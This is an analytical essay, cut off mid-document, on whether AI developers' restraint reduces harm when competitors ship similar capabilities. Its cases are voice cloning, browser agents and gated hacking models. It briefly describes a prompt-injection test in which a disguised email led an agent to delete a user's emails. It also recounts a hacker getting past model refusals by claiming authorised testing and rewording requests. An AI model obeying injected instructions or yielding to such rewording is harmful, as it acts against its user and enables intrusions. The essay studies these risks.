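# Does one AI developer's restraint reduce risk when competitors ship the same capability?

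## What counts as restraint, and who bears the risk

AI developers sometimes build a capability, judge it dangerous, and then release it late, to a few people, or not at all. It is hard to tell what this achieves when a competitor sells nearly the same thing. OpenAI was in that position on 29 March 2024, when it described its Voice Engine model in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). Voice Engine uses text and a single 15-second recording to generate speech that closely resembles the speaker. OpenAI had built the model in late 2022 and had let a small group of partners test it since late 2023. It decided to "preview but not widely release" the technology because of the potential for misuse.

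The Associated Press reported the same day, in Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024), that start-ups were already selling voice cloning, some of them to the general public. Entrepreneur reported that one of them, ElevenLabs, had reached a valuation of $1.1 billion that January, about a year after its beta launch. Authorities in New Hampshire were investigating robocalls that had used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to target thousands of voters just before the presidential primary. OpenAI's decision took none of the existing tools off the market, so it could have reduced risk only by affecting what other people did. Would-be impersonators might not settle for a start-up's product, banks might stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and other developers and lawmakers might follow OpenAI's lead.

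### The forms restraint takes

Restraint here means a developer's choice, for safety reasons, to withhold, delay or limit a capability it could have released. This excludes cases in which a government decides. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspended access worldwide to its most capable models after a US export control order (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). On 26 June the US government allowed some American companies to have one of them (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Customers lost access as they would have under a voluntary pause, but the suspension is not evidence about Anthropic's own willingness to hold back.

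The safety condition rules out much more. Perplexity, an AI search company, opened its Comet browser on 9 July 2025 only to subscribers on a $200-a-month plan and some people from a waitlist, then made it free to everyone on 2 October. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost after three-month limited rollout*, Perplexity talked about unprecedented demand and how fast it could send out invitations. That makes the release an ordinary staged launch, although it looks like a cautious pilot from outside.

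Developers' motives for restraint are often mixed, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the reason the developer gives. OpenAI applied to trademark the name Voice Engine ten days before it announced that it would hold the product back. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of a withheld model "a PR success, if nothing else". Motive matters more for how long a company will keep withholding a tool than for the immediate effect on harm, since a fraudster can't use a tool he can't get, whatever the company's reasons.

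A developer's restraint applies to a capability, which may be only part of what a model can do. When OpenAI announced that it would not release Voice Engine widely, the model already supplied the preset voices in ChatGPT. Since November 2023 it had also supplied six preset voices to outside developers, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor, according to *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. OpenAI withheld the option for customers to create a voice from a recording they supplied. That restriction had hardly changed by October 2026. Every customer of OpenAI's programming interface could then create a new voice from a written description, but only "eligible customers" could copy a voice from a recording.

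The simplest form of restraint is withholding a system outright, though developers that withhold one from the public usually still give a few partners access. Scientific American named OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which the company temporarily withheld in 2019, as the last system before April 2026 that a major developer had deemed too dangerous for the public. That count seems too strict, because it leaves out Voice Engine, and the Associated Press noted that OpenAI had also announced its video generator Sora without releasing it widely.

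A small pilot lets a developer learn from a limited number of ordinary users. In August 2025, Anthropic began one for its browser agent, an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and submits forms for its user, starting with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic argued in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that internal testing cannot reproduce the range of sites people visit and requests they make, and that attackers keep inventing new tricks. The pilot users were therefore both customers and test subjects, and Anthropic asked for people whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

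Gated access is release only to customers or partners the developer has approved. Like a pilot, it reaches few users, but the developer chooses them because it trusts them with something dangerous, not because they will use the product in ordinary ways, and the restriction can last indefinitely. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced gated access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026) it gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In October 2026 it expanded a separate verification programme for security professionals, which now has three tiers of access, and moved the existing Glasswing members into it. A developer can also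 check each use. An approved OpenAI customer who wants to copy a voice must upload a second recording of the same speaker reading a set sentence of consent.

The mildest form of restraint is to release a model to everyone but block some uses. The developer relies on safeguards (consent checks, refusals, classifiers, monitoring and account bans) to prevent harm. Anthropic moved to this form on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Its classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse, flag requests that involve hacking, biology or chemistry, or that appear aimed at distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and conceded that the classifiers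 would also catch harmless requests. Most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model.

This last form counts as restraint, though it could also be called responsible product design, because a user who runs into a block can try a competitor, just as a user who never got access can. The forms also overlap. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, it also released the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted for approved defenders. It kept the two-version arrangement for the successor models described in its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September.

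### Who chooses the provider, and who gets hurt

With most consumer goods, a defect would injure the buyer, so buyers have some reason to prefer a careful maker. This is only sometimes true of AI products. The effect of restraint changes a lot when the person choosing the provider is not the person at risk.

Voice cloning generates speech that sounds like a particular person from a short recording. In voice-cloning fraud, the fraudster chooses the tool, but the harm falls on a third party, either the person who believes the call or the person whose voice it imitates. OpenAI required its early partners to get explicit consent from each speaker and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. A fraudster gains nothing from such requirements and would look for another tool. One company's restraint therefore protects victims only to the extent that the remaining tools are worse, more expensive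 or better policed.

Restraint also hurts honest users. Doctors at a neuroscience institute in OpenAI's pilot used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech, working from a video she had recorded for a school project. A similar patient whose doctors were not in the pilot would have had to use a rival's product or go without.

Browser agents are closer to the ordinary consumer case, because the user chooses the agent and is usually the one harmed when it goes wrong. The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document to make an AI agent act against its user. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email disguised as a message from the employer contained instructions to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene". The agent, which did not yet have its newer defences, deleted the user's emails without asking. Users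 who go without a browser agent avoid this danger, but those who switch to a rival's agent are exposed to its failure rate, which may be higher or lower.

Self-interest should lead users to choose the safer agent, but they can't easily tell which one that is. They may not be able to see the malicious text, and any page the agent opens could carry an attack, as Anthropic stressed when it widened access in November 2025. A user's choice can also harm other people. If a hidden instruction tricks an agent into forwarding its owner's mailbox to an attacker, everyone who ever wrote to the owner is exposed.

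With hacking tools, as with voice cloning, attackers choose the tool and the harm falls on others, in this case the owners of vulnerable software and the people who depend on them. But defenders can use the same hacking tool before attackers do, and their fixes are lasting. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The maintainers fixed the flaw, so an attacker who later gets an equally capable model from a less careful company won't find it on an updated machine.

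Early access to a voice-cloning model helps defenders much less. The most a bank can do is stop accepting voices as proof of identity, which OpenAI urged banks to do in 2024, and it does not need access to Voice Engine to do that. The value of a head start still depends on how defenders use it. More than a week after the Mythos announcement, Scientific American reported that 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found remained unpatched.

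### The two positions

Those who favour restraint make two independent claims for it, neither of which requires it to stop any fraudsters immediately. The first is that it provides time to prepare. A developer that uses its lead time, the period before others offer the same capability, to warn or equip the people at risk may reduce harm even if every rival catches up later. The programmer Simon Willison took this view of Mythos on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The second claim is that restraint sets norms. OpenAI presented its preview of Voice Engine as the start of a public conversation about responsible use, and Anthropic invited other AI companies to help it set standards for the industry.

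The opposing view is that restraint only moves users to less careful providers, and some of the evidence for it comes from the restrained companies themselves. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that capabilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, potentially to actors with no commitment to deploying them safely. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, the journalist Mathew Ingram called it "pretty obvious" that hostile developers would probably develop them too. Restraint is hardest to defend when a matching open-weight model is available, because anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, and its maker cannot withdraw it. From then on, another developer's access limits stop only people who lack the skill or hardware to run the open model.

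A stronger version of this position holds that restraint can increase harm. A provider's safeguards cover only the people who use its product. If OpenAI had sold Voice Engine widely with consent checks and watermarks, some customers who instead went to start-ups would have been subject to both. The strength of this argument depends on the substitution share, the fraction of a restrained developer's would-be users who turn to a rival instead of going without. When the rival's product does more harm per user, there may be a break-even share above which restraint raises total harm. The people most intent on misuse probably switch more readily than other users, so the share for all users could understate the share among them.

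Both camps also appeal to marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what other available tools already make possible, but they often disagree about what to compare the release with. Anthropic justified Fable 5's safeguards by saying that such models could give attackers help they could not get from other sources, such as an internet search engine. The same release would add less risk when compared with a rival's model of similar strength. Swire reported that many cybersecurity professors saw Mythos as "pretty much more of the same", and if they were right, its marginal risk was modest even in April 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, though the tests included almost no active defences.

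Total risk keeps growing if every developer releases on the grounds that its own release adds only a little to what competitors already offer. Low marginal risk seems to favour release for each of them, since holding back would prevent little harm.

### The three main cases

The dates below show that the developers' positions relative to competitors differed across the three cases. OpenAI held back voice cloning when others were already selling it. Anthropic's browser pilot began amid a wave of launches. AfroTech, relaying CNBC, reported that OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 and that Google added its Gemini assistant to Chrome that September. Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025) confirmed that Perplexity's Comet browser had a limited launch in July and a broad release in October. With Mythos, Anthropic appears to have been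 ahead of all its competitors. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) documents the stages of the browser pilot, and *Claude in Chrome is generally available* documents its end.

| Case | What the developer held back | From when to when | Rivals with something close |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, voice cloning | Copying a voice from a customer's own recording | From 29 March 2024; still gated in October 2026 | ElevenLabs and other start-ups, already on sale |
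| Anthropic, browser agent | Access beyond a pilot group | 1,000 users on 26 August 2025; 10,000 on 16 September; all Max subscribers on 24 November; all paid plans, in beta, on 18 December; general availability on paid plans in 2026 | OpenAI's Operator (January 2025); Perplexity's Comet (July 2025, free from October); Gemini in Chrome (September 2025) |
| Anthropic, Mythos | At first the whole model; later only its hacking and biology capabilities | Whole model from 7 April to 9 June 2026; the riskier uses still gated in November 2026 | A new OpenAI model in limited release (26 June 2026); GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon by November 2026 |

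"Something close" is a loose standard, and it is loosest in the last row. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compared GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon with Anthropic's November 2026 models on coding, business workflows and scientific research. The scores suggest that the rivals were close to Anthropic's models in general ability, but they don't show whether the rivals could match Mythos at breaking into computers.

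The starting date in that row is also debatable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company had first planned to release Mythos in February 2026 but delayed wide access for four months to build safeguards, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). By his account, the restraint began about two months before the public heard of it.

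## When one developer's restraint lowers total harm

### The break-even share

Suppose a careful developer is deciding whether to release a capability that a rival already sells. If it releases, N people will use its version and cause harm at an average rate of a per person. If it holds back, a share s of them (the substitution share) will use the rival's version instead, with an average rate of b, and the rest will go without. Total harm from this group is Na with release and Nsb with restraint, so restraint changes harm by N(sb − a). Restraint lowers harm if s is below the break-even share, a/b, and raises it if s is above.

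In a hypothetical example, the careful developer has 100,000 would-be users, who would cause 2 harms per 10,000 people on its service and 6 per 10,000 on the rival's. The break-even share is then one third, so withholding the capability lowers total harm if fewer than a third of these users switch to the rival and the rest go without.

| Share who switch to the rival | Harms if the developer releases | Harms if it holds back | Effect of restraint |
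|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 fewer |
| 0.2 | 20 | 12 | 8 fewer |
| One third | 20 | 20 | None |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 10 more |
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 40 more |

The number of users and the absolute harm rates affect how much restraint changes total harm, but not whether the change is an increase or a decrease. If a rival is three times as harmful, the break-even share is one third, whether the rates are 2 and 6 or 200 and 600. If the rival is at least as careful as the developer holding back, the break-even share is 1 or more, so restraint can't raise total harm through switching, even if every user switches.

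The argument that restraint backfires depends on the rival being clearly worse, which is hard to reconcile with another common complaint, that careful developers' safeguards hardly work. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, described a case documented by OALABS Research in which a not very skilled hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. If safeguards were usually that weak, a would be close to b for this kind of misuse, and withholding the model could hardly do more harm than releasing it. But this is only one case, and it came to light because the hacker succeeded. Researchers are less likely to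 find attempts that ended with a refusal.

### Which users count

The calculation assumes that all would-be users are alike, which is badly wrong for fraud. Suppose that 20 fraudsters among the 100,000 users cause all 20 harms, and that the developer's restraint sends a fifth of the honest users and 18 of the fraudsters to the rival. The overall substitution share is still about 0.2, which is below one third. But each of the 18 fraudsters does three times as much harm on the rival's service, so together they cause 54 harms, 34 more than without the restraint. The condition gives the right answer only if s is the share of the harm that moves, which can be much larger than the share of the people.

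Some malicious users may choose a laxer provider regardless of what the careful developer does. If a fraudster does this, the careful developer's restraint doesn't protect his victims, but it still makes the product less useful to honest users.

The decision does matter for him if the careful developer's product is enough better or cheaper to be worth the trouble of getting past its safeguards, because withholding it then forces him to use a worse tool. The rival's looser safeguards raise his harm rate on its service, while its weaker capability lowers it. For a hacking model well ahead of everything else, b could be lower than a even if the rival had no safeguards. Anthropic believed it was in this position with Mythos in April 2026. OpenAI had much less reason to believe this about Voice Engine.

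Milder forms of restraint change which users leave for a competitor. When a developer releases a model but blocks some requests, only people whose requests are blocked have a reason to leave. Most honest users stay, and the developer's monitoring continues to give others whatever protection it provides. Those who leave will be disproportionately malicious, though they will include some honest users whom the classifiers blocked by mistake. Blocking therefore burdens honest users less than withholding the model does, but whether it reduces harm among the users it turns away still depends on the same condition.

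### Lead time and lasting defences

If no rival has the capability yet, restraint prevents all of the harm from this group until one does. If the invented rates are yearly and half of the would-be users eventually switch, release would lead to 20 harms a year, while restraint would lead to none until the rival arrives and 30 a year afterwards. A one-year lead therefore prevents 20 harms, which the 10 extra harms a year would take two years to offset. In general, each month of lead time offsets a/(sb − a) months of later excess, which is two months here.

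If the developer releases once the rival arrives, it will still have prevented 20 harms by waiting, and it avoids most of the later excess. In the model, this delay does better than either immediate release or permanent withholding. But the developer has to notice when a rival has caught up, which may be hard if the rival is also keeping its system private. Some users may also have settled on the rival's product by then and stay there.

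The developer can also use the delay to improve its safeguards. If it cuts its harm rate from 2 to 1 per 10,000, a later release causes 10 harms a year instead of the 20 an immediate release would have caused. The lower harm rate also reduces the break-even share to one sixth, which weakens the case for further delay.

Defences that outlast the lead time can change the result permanently. Suppose banks, software maintainers and others at risk use the lead time to cut future harm by a fraction d, whichever provider an attacker uses. Restraint then leads to Nsb(1 − d) harms once the rival arrives, and the break-even share rises to a/(b(1 − d)). In the example, defences that prevent a third of the harm raise the break-even share from one third to one half, so restraint no longer increases total harm at a substitution share of 0.5.

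This calculation attributes all the defences to restraint, which is justified only if defenders wouldn't have built them after an ordinary release. A public release also warns people and gives every defender the tool. If maintainers would have made the same fixes a year later anyway, restraint adds one year of protection. The value of d also varies between capabilities, and software patches should raise it more than warnings about cloned voices do.

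### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

If everyone switches to an equally harmful rival, restraint does not reduce total harm. People have long used this possibility as a moral defence. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined that defence in his paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought most people would not take the argument very seriously once they considered actual cases, but he also found it very hard to refute, particularly for someone who judges decisions mainly or wholly by their consequences.

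Glover separated the claim that someone else will do it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) lists his example of the second claim, the "Baked Bean Bandits", among its key points. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm.

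Suppose five developers cause 4 harms each, and nine tenths of any one developer's users would switch to an equally harmful rival if it withdrew. Each developer can truthfully argue that withdrawing alone would prevent only 0.4 harms. These add up to 2 harms, but if all five withdrew, all 20 would be prevented. Under the principle of divisibility, each developer would be responsible for 4 harms. That seems a better way to assign blame, but it gives little guidance to a developer that can't control the others, because its own withdrawal would still prevent only 0.4 harms, or fewer if its rivals are worse.

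Glover had another reply, which Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) call "spirals". An act that seems to make no difference may still make one by influencing what other people do. This reply challenges the assumption that rivals' behaviour is fixed. Whether one developer's restraint influences its rivals is a factual question, so it has to be checked for each capability.

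The notes also cover his treatment of fairness. Someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote doesn't create extra work for other voters. A developer that releases while its competitors hold back is more like the person who stops pushing, because it makes them lose more by holding back.

Glover also discussed Bernard Williams's argument about integrity. In Williams's example, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons is offered a job developing them and knows that a keener colleague will take it if he refuses. This is the case in which everyone switches to a worse rival, so by consequences alone the chemist should accept. Williams thought this verdict ignored the chemist's own commitments. An AI developer could refuse to sell a capability on the same grounds, and the refusal might be admirable, but it would not be a reason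 to expect fewer victims.

Environmental economists treat replaceability as a matter of degree and call it leakage. If one country taxes carbon emissions, some production may move abroad. The leakage rate is the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. The equivalent for AI is sb/a, and restraint lowers total harm as long as it stays below 100%. In the worked example, leakage is 60% when a fifth of users switch and 150% when half do.

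The comparison with carbon leakage may make AI restraint look better than it is. Moving a steelworks is expensive and takes years. Foreign producers with limited capacity may also raise prices as demand shifts to them, so some buyers go without. A voice-cloning service can often take on another thousand customers the same day at the same price, though one short of computing power faces limits more like those of the steel producers. Governments can also limit carbon leakage by charging importers for the emissions behind their goods, while a developer has no such power over its rivals.

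Marginal risk is the same idea applied to release, since a release adds N(a − sb) harms compared with withholding. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. The paper is about open-weight models, but the steps suit other releases too. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how much of that harm already happens, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of what the model adds, judges how easily people could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The paper applies these steps to seven published studies of misuse and finds six of the studies incomplete.

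In their own preliminary assessments, the answer depended heavily on the type of misuse. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, where attackers and defenders already had good tools. They judged that open models added considerable risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, because users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models could run on a phone or laptop.

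In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assessment was reasonable at the time, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences did. By June 2026, Uren was reporting that open-weight models were speeding up both attacks and the discovery of flaws for expert users, so a developer deciding in 2026 could not rely on the 2024 assessment.

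They also acknowledged that their framework is an incomplete guide to release. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks or measuring what is lost by not releasing, and it can't cover risks nobody has thought of. The break-even condition has the same gaps. It includes the fraud that restraint might prevent but omits the benefit to the patient whose doctors could have restored her voice.

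### Several developers deciding separately

When no one has yet released a dangerous capability, whether it gets released may depend on the most optimistic developer. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argued that if several well-meaning agents can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best.

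One developer's restraint does more to prevent a first release when its competitors are also reluctant. If each of five developers independently has a 0.1 probability of releasing the capability, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one of them rules out release, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, a drop of about 7 percentage points. If each had a 0.5 probability, the same commitment would lower the chance only from 97% to 94%.

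The 0.1 is an assumption here, but the original model explains where such a probability could come from. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), gives an action a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each agent sees V plus a random error and acts if the total is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that a given agent wrongly acts is p = 1 − F(−V), and the probability that at least one of N agents does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly acting. The chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

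None of these agents is selfish, and their estimates are right on average, but the highest estimate decides the outcome. The same thing happens in auctions. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid more than every other bidder thought was right.

The proposed remedy is a principle of conformity, under which an agent should be less willing to act alone than its own estimate of the action's value suggests. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much less, assuming that true values and errors are both normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to 1. By the same reasoning, an AI developer inclined to release something that all its competitors have held back should suspect that it has missed a danger they saw.

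This argument barely applies to voice cloning, because the first release had already happened when OpenAI made its choice. It applies better to Mythos, or to an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw after release. Even in those cases, a second developer with a hundred times as many customers may add far more harm than the first.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Developers watch one another, and how the other four respond can matter more than the fifth developer's withdrawal. If its restraint persuades each of them to halve its probability of release to 0.05, the overall chance falls from 41% to 19%. If they instead see a market opportunity and double it to 0.2, the overall chance rises to 59%. They also have commercial reasons to release, which the model leaves out, so they might release even if they all agreed about the danger.

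It is also unclear whether the world needs more conformity. In the model, having several independent agents helps when the action is good, because one cautious agent can't stop it. The critique *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that the historical record does not support their principle. The probabilities show how a bad release can happen among well-meaning developers, but whether a particular release would be bad is a separate judgement.

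### What users did when other suppliers withdrew

The substitution share has to be measured, and the closest available studies are of products other than AI. The most detailed evidence comes from pornography websites. In 2023, US states began requiring adult websites to verify users' ages. Pornhub, the largest, blocked visitors from most of those states, while its competitor XVideos ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

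*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in states with age-verification laws to an estimate of what they would have been without the laws, based on searches in states that had not adopted one. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another state, rose by 23.6%. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results held up across 3,200 estimates made with different choices of method. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), has the same headline figures.

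The 48% gain and the 51% drop are each relative to that site's own earlier searches, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the share of people who switched. If XVideos had started with half as many searches as Pornhub, a 48% gain would have replaced less than half of what Pornhub lost. Google Trends also measures each search term against its own peak, so it can't show how many searches moved from one site to the other.

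Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of about 550,000 US internet users from 2022 to 2024 and compared people in states where Pornhub shut down with people in states where it had not. Before the shutdowns, users spent 2.39 minutes per device per week on the sites, among the 25 most visited adult sites, that later restricted access. One to two months after the shutdowns, 59% of that time was still going to the same sites, which the researchers attributed mainly to VPNs. Another 21% had moved to sites without restrictions, and the remaining 21% was no longer spent on adult sites.

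These figures give a substitution share of 0.21 if all the time once spent on the restricted sites is counted, or 0.5 if the time VPN users kept spending there is left out. In the invented example, where the break-even share is one third, restraint would look helpful at 0.21 and harmful at 0.5. The right figure for the condition is 0.5, because people who get round a restriction still use the careful provider and cause the same harm as before. Only people the restriction keeps out can reduce harm by stopping or raise it by switching, and their time split about evenly between the two.

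Switching is probably easier in this market than it would be for many AI products. The sites are free and nearly interchangeable, and the people affected were already in the habit of using them, whereas someone who has never used a withheld AI model has no habit to keep up. There is also no equivalent of a VPN for reaching a model that its developer withholds worldwide, though a person could get around gated access with a borrowed account or false credentials. The study covered only adults and missed private browsing, where much of this activity presumably takes place.

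Almost all the time that users moved elsewhere went to two large competitors. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to fringe sites outside the top 25. If AI users behave similarly, the relevant harm rate is that of the best-known rivals, which may be much lower than that of the laxest service available. Ordinary customers seem more likely to behave this way than criminals, who have a reason to look for laxer services.

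Pornhub had earlier restricted itself without a state law requiring it, which is closer to what AI developers do. After a newspaper column about child sexual abuse material on the site, it removed every video from unverified uploaders. Brown and colleagues cite a study by Madio and co-authors, which found from website traffic that the removal sent users to competing sites. So users also switch when a company itself decides to restrict its service, although Brown and colleagues' summary doesn't include the share who switched.

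Estimates of how much harm moves elsewhere can depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two communities that left the discussion site Reddit for their own websites. One was r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a forum for self-described involuntary celibates, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The researchers collected posts for 120 days before and after each move and fitted trend lines to each period. At the time of the move, daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels.

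The totals in their data are less encouraging about Reddit's measures. The number of people posting in the Donald community fell from about 80,000 before the move to 38,500 after it, but posts and comments fell only from 2.95 million to 2.67 million. Incels went from about 18,000 people posting to 2,300, yet their posts and comments rose from 358,000 to 411,000. Activity dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. Some of the Donald community's recovery followed the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. r/Incels had been growing fast before its ban, so it might have become much larger if it had stayed on Reddit. Still, the people who moved were the most active posters.

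The Donald community also became more hostile, with the proportion of toxic posts rising by about 32% among 8,651 users whom the researchers could match by name across both sites. They found no significant rise in toxicity among the Incels. If toxicity stands in for the harm rate, the break-even share for the Donald community is about 76%. The new site had 48% as many people posting as the old one, well below that share, but 90% as many posts, well above it. Reddit's action therefore looks successful if harm depends on how many people take part, but counterproductive if it depends on how much they write. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cautioned that the link between online toxicity and real-world harm is still unclear.

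A forum is harder to replace than a tool because a new forum is of little use until other members arrive. Someone who wants to clone a voice can switch tools alone in a few minutes. On the other hand, the organisers of both forums had prepared or arranged the moves and urged members to follow, and users of an AI product would not normally have that help. The finding that the heaviest users moved is the most likely to apply to AI, since a developer worried about misuse is mostly worried about a small, determined group.

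Criminals who buy malicious software are even closer to that group. Since 2024 an international police effort, Operation Endgame, has shut down services that supply it. According to Uren, citing an analysis by the security company Proofpoint, criminals moved to the password-stealing program Rhadamanthys as the police took down its competitors. In November 2025 the police took down Rhadamanthys, and its customers had to look for alternatives again. Suppliers often came back. Bumblebee, a program that installs other malware, disappeared in May 2024 and had returned by October. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six.

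Uren's account includes no count of customers, so it can't provide a substitution share. It does suggest that switching suppliers was difficult even for determined criminals. They had to spend time rebuilding their attacks around a new supplier, and the takedowns made sellers more suspicious and stricter about whom they would deal with. An AI developer that holds back causes only the rebuilding delay, and only for people who would have used its product. Police can also return to the same target, as they did with Bumblebee in May 2025, but a developer that withholds its own model can't remove the rival's.

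## Voice cloning, withheld while rivals sold it

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022, then tested it internally on a mix of public and private voice samples. In summer 2023 it began showing the technology to senior policymakers around the world. It first used the model publicly that September, when it added the model's preset voices to ChatGPT, as OpenAI explained in June 2024.

Edwards (2024), in *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won't Release the Tech Yet*, reported that OpenAI had planned to let developers sign up for a Voice Engine pilot in March 2024, then scaled the plan back after thinking more about the ethics. The immediate alternative to the 29 March preview was therefore a developer pilot, a much smaller release than a voice-copying feature in ChatGPT. Even the few partners who got access could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices.

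When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, which handles speech directly, it limited that model's audio to preset voices too. On 22 December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to what OpenAI now called Custom Voices, and described it as a way for organisations to speak to customers in a "unique brand voice". Only eligible customers could have it, and they had to ask an account director or the sales team. The documentation of October 2026 kept that rule and capped each organisation at 20 voices made from recordings. Neither document explains what makes a customer eligible, so it is hard to tell how much the rule screens out dangerous customers and how much it selects large ones.

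OpenAI offers a partial substitute for voice cloning by letting any developer create a voice from a written description. It tells customers not to ask for an imitation of a named person, and the voices work only in GPT-Live, its service for spoken conversation. A business that wants a distinctive voice, but not a particular person's, no longer needs to go to a rival for it, though the option doesn't help a patient who wants her own voice back.

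### How a short recording becomes a voice

Voice Engine learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a given speaker would most probably make for a given text, including accent and speaking style. To copy a new voice, the operator supplies a 15-second sample and its transcript. The model then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, a process called diffusion, until the audio resembles that speaker saying the new words. This requires no further training, so a scammer needs little more than a clip, which he might find in social media videos posted by a victim's relative.

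A provider can intervene before it creates a voice or after someone has used it. OpenAI's main check before creation is a consent recording. The speaker reads a set sentence in one of 16 languages, stating that the voice is theirs and that they agree to have it copied. The system rejects any departure from the script. Someone who has only collected clips of a victim is unlikely to have a recording of the victim saying that sentence.

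The speaker match stops an impostor from reading the consent sentence himself and attaching a clip of the victim. The software compares the consent recording with the sample, usually using speaker embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise how a voice sounds), and rejects the request if the voices differ. The consent recording and the match provide little protection separately. Without the match, anyone could consent on someone else's behalf, and without the required sentence, an impostor could submit the same found clip as both recordings.

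A list of barred voices blocks copies that sound too much like prominent people, whether or not the customer claims permission, but it can't protect private individuals. OpenAI argued in 2024 that any broad release of voice cloning should have both such a list and a check on the speaker's consent.

OpenAI monitored how partners used Voice Engine and watermarked its output with a hidden signal that lets an investigator trace the audio to the provider. These measures may help catch a fraudster or close their account, but someone who answers a frightening phone call has no practical way to check for a watermark before deciding whether to send money.

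### What the rivals asked for

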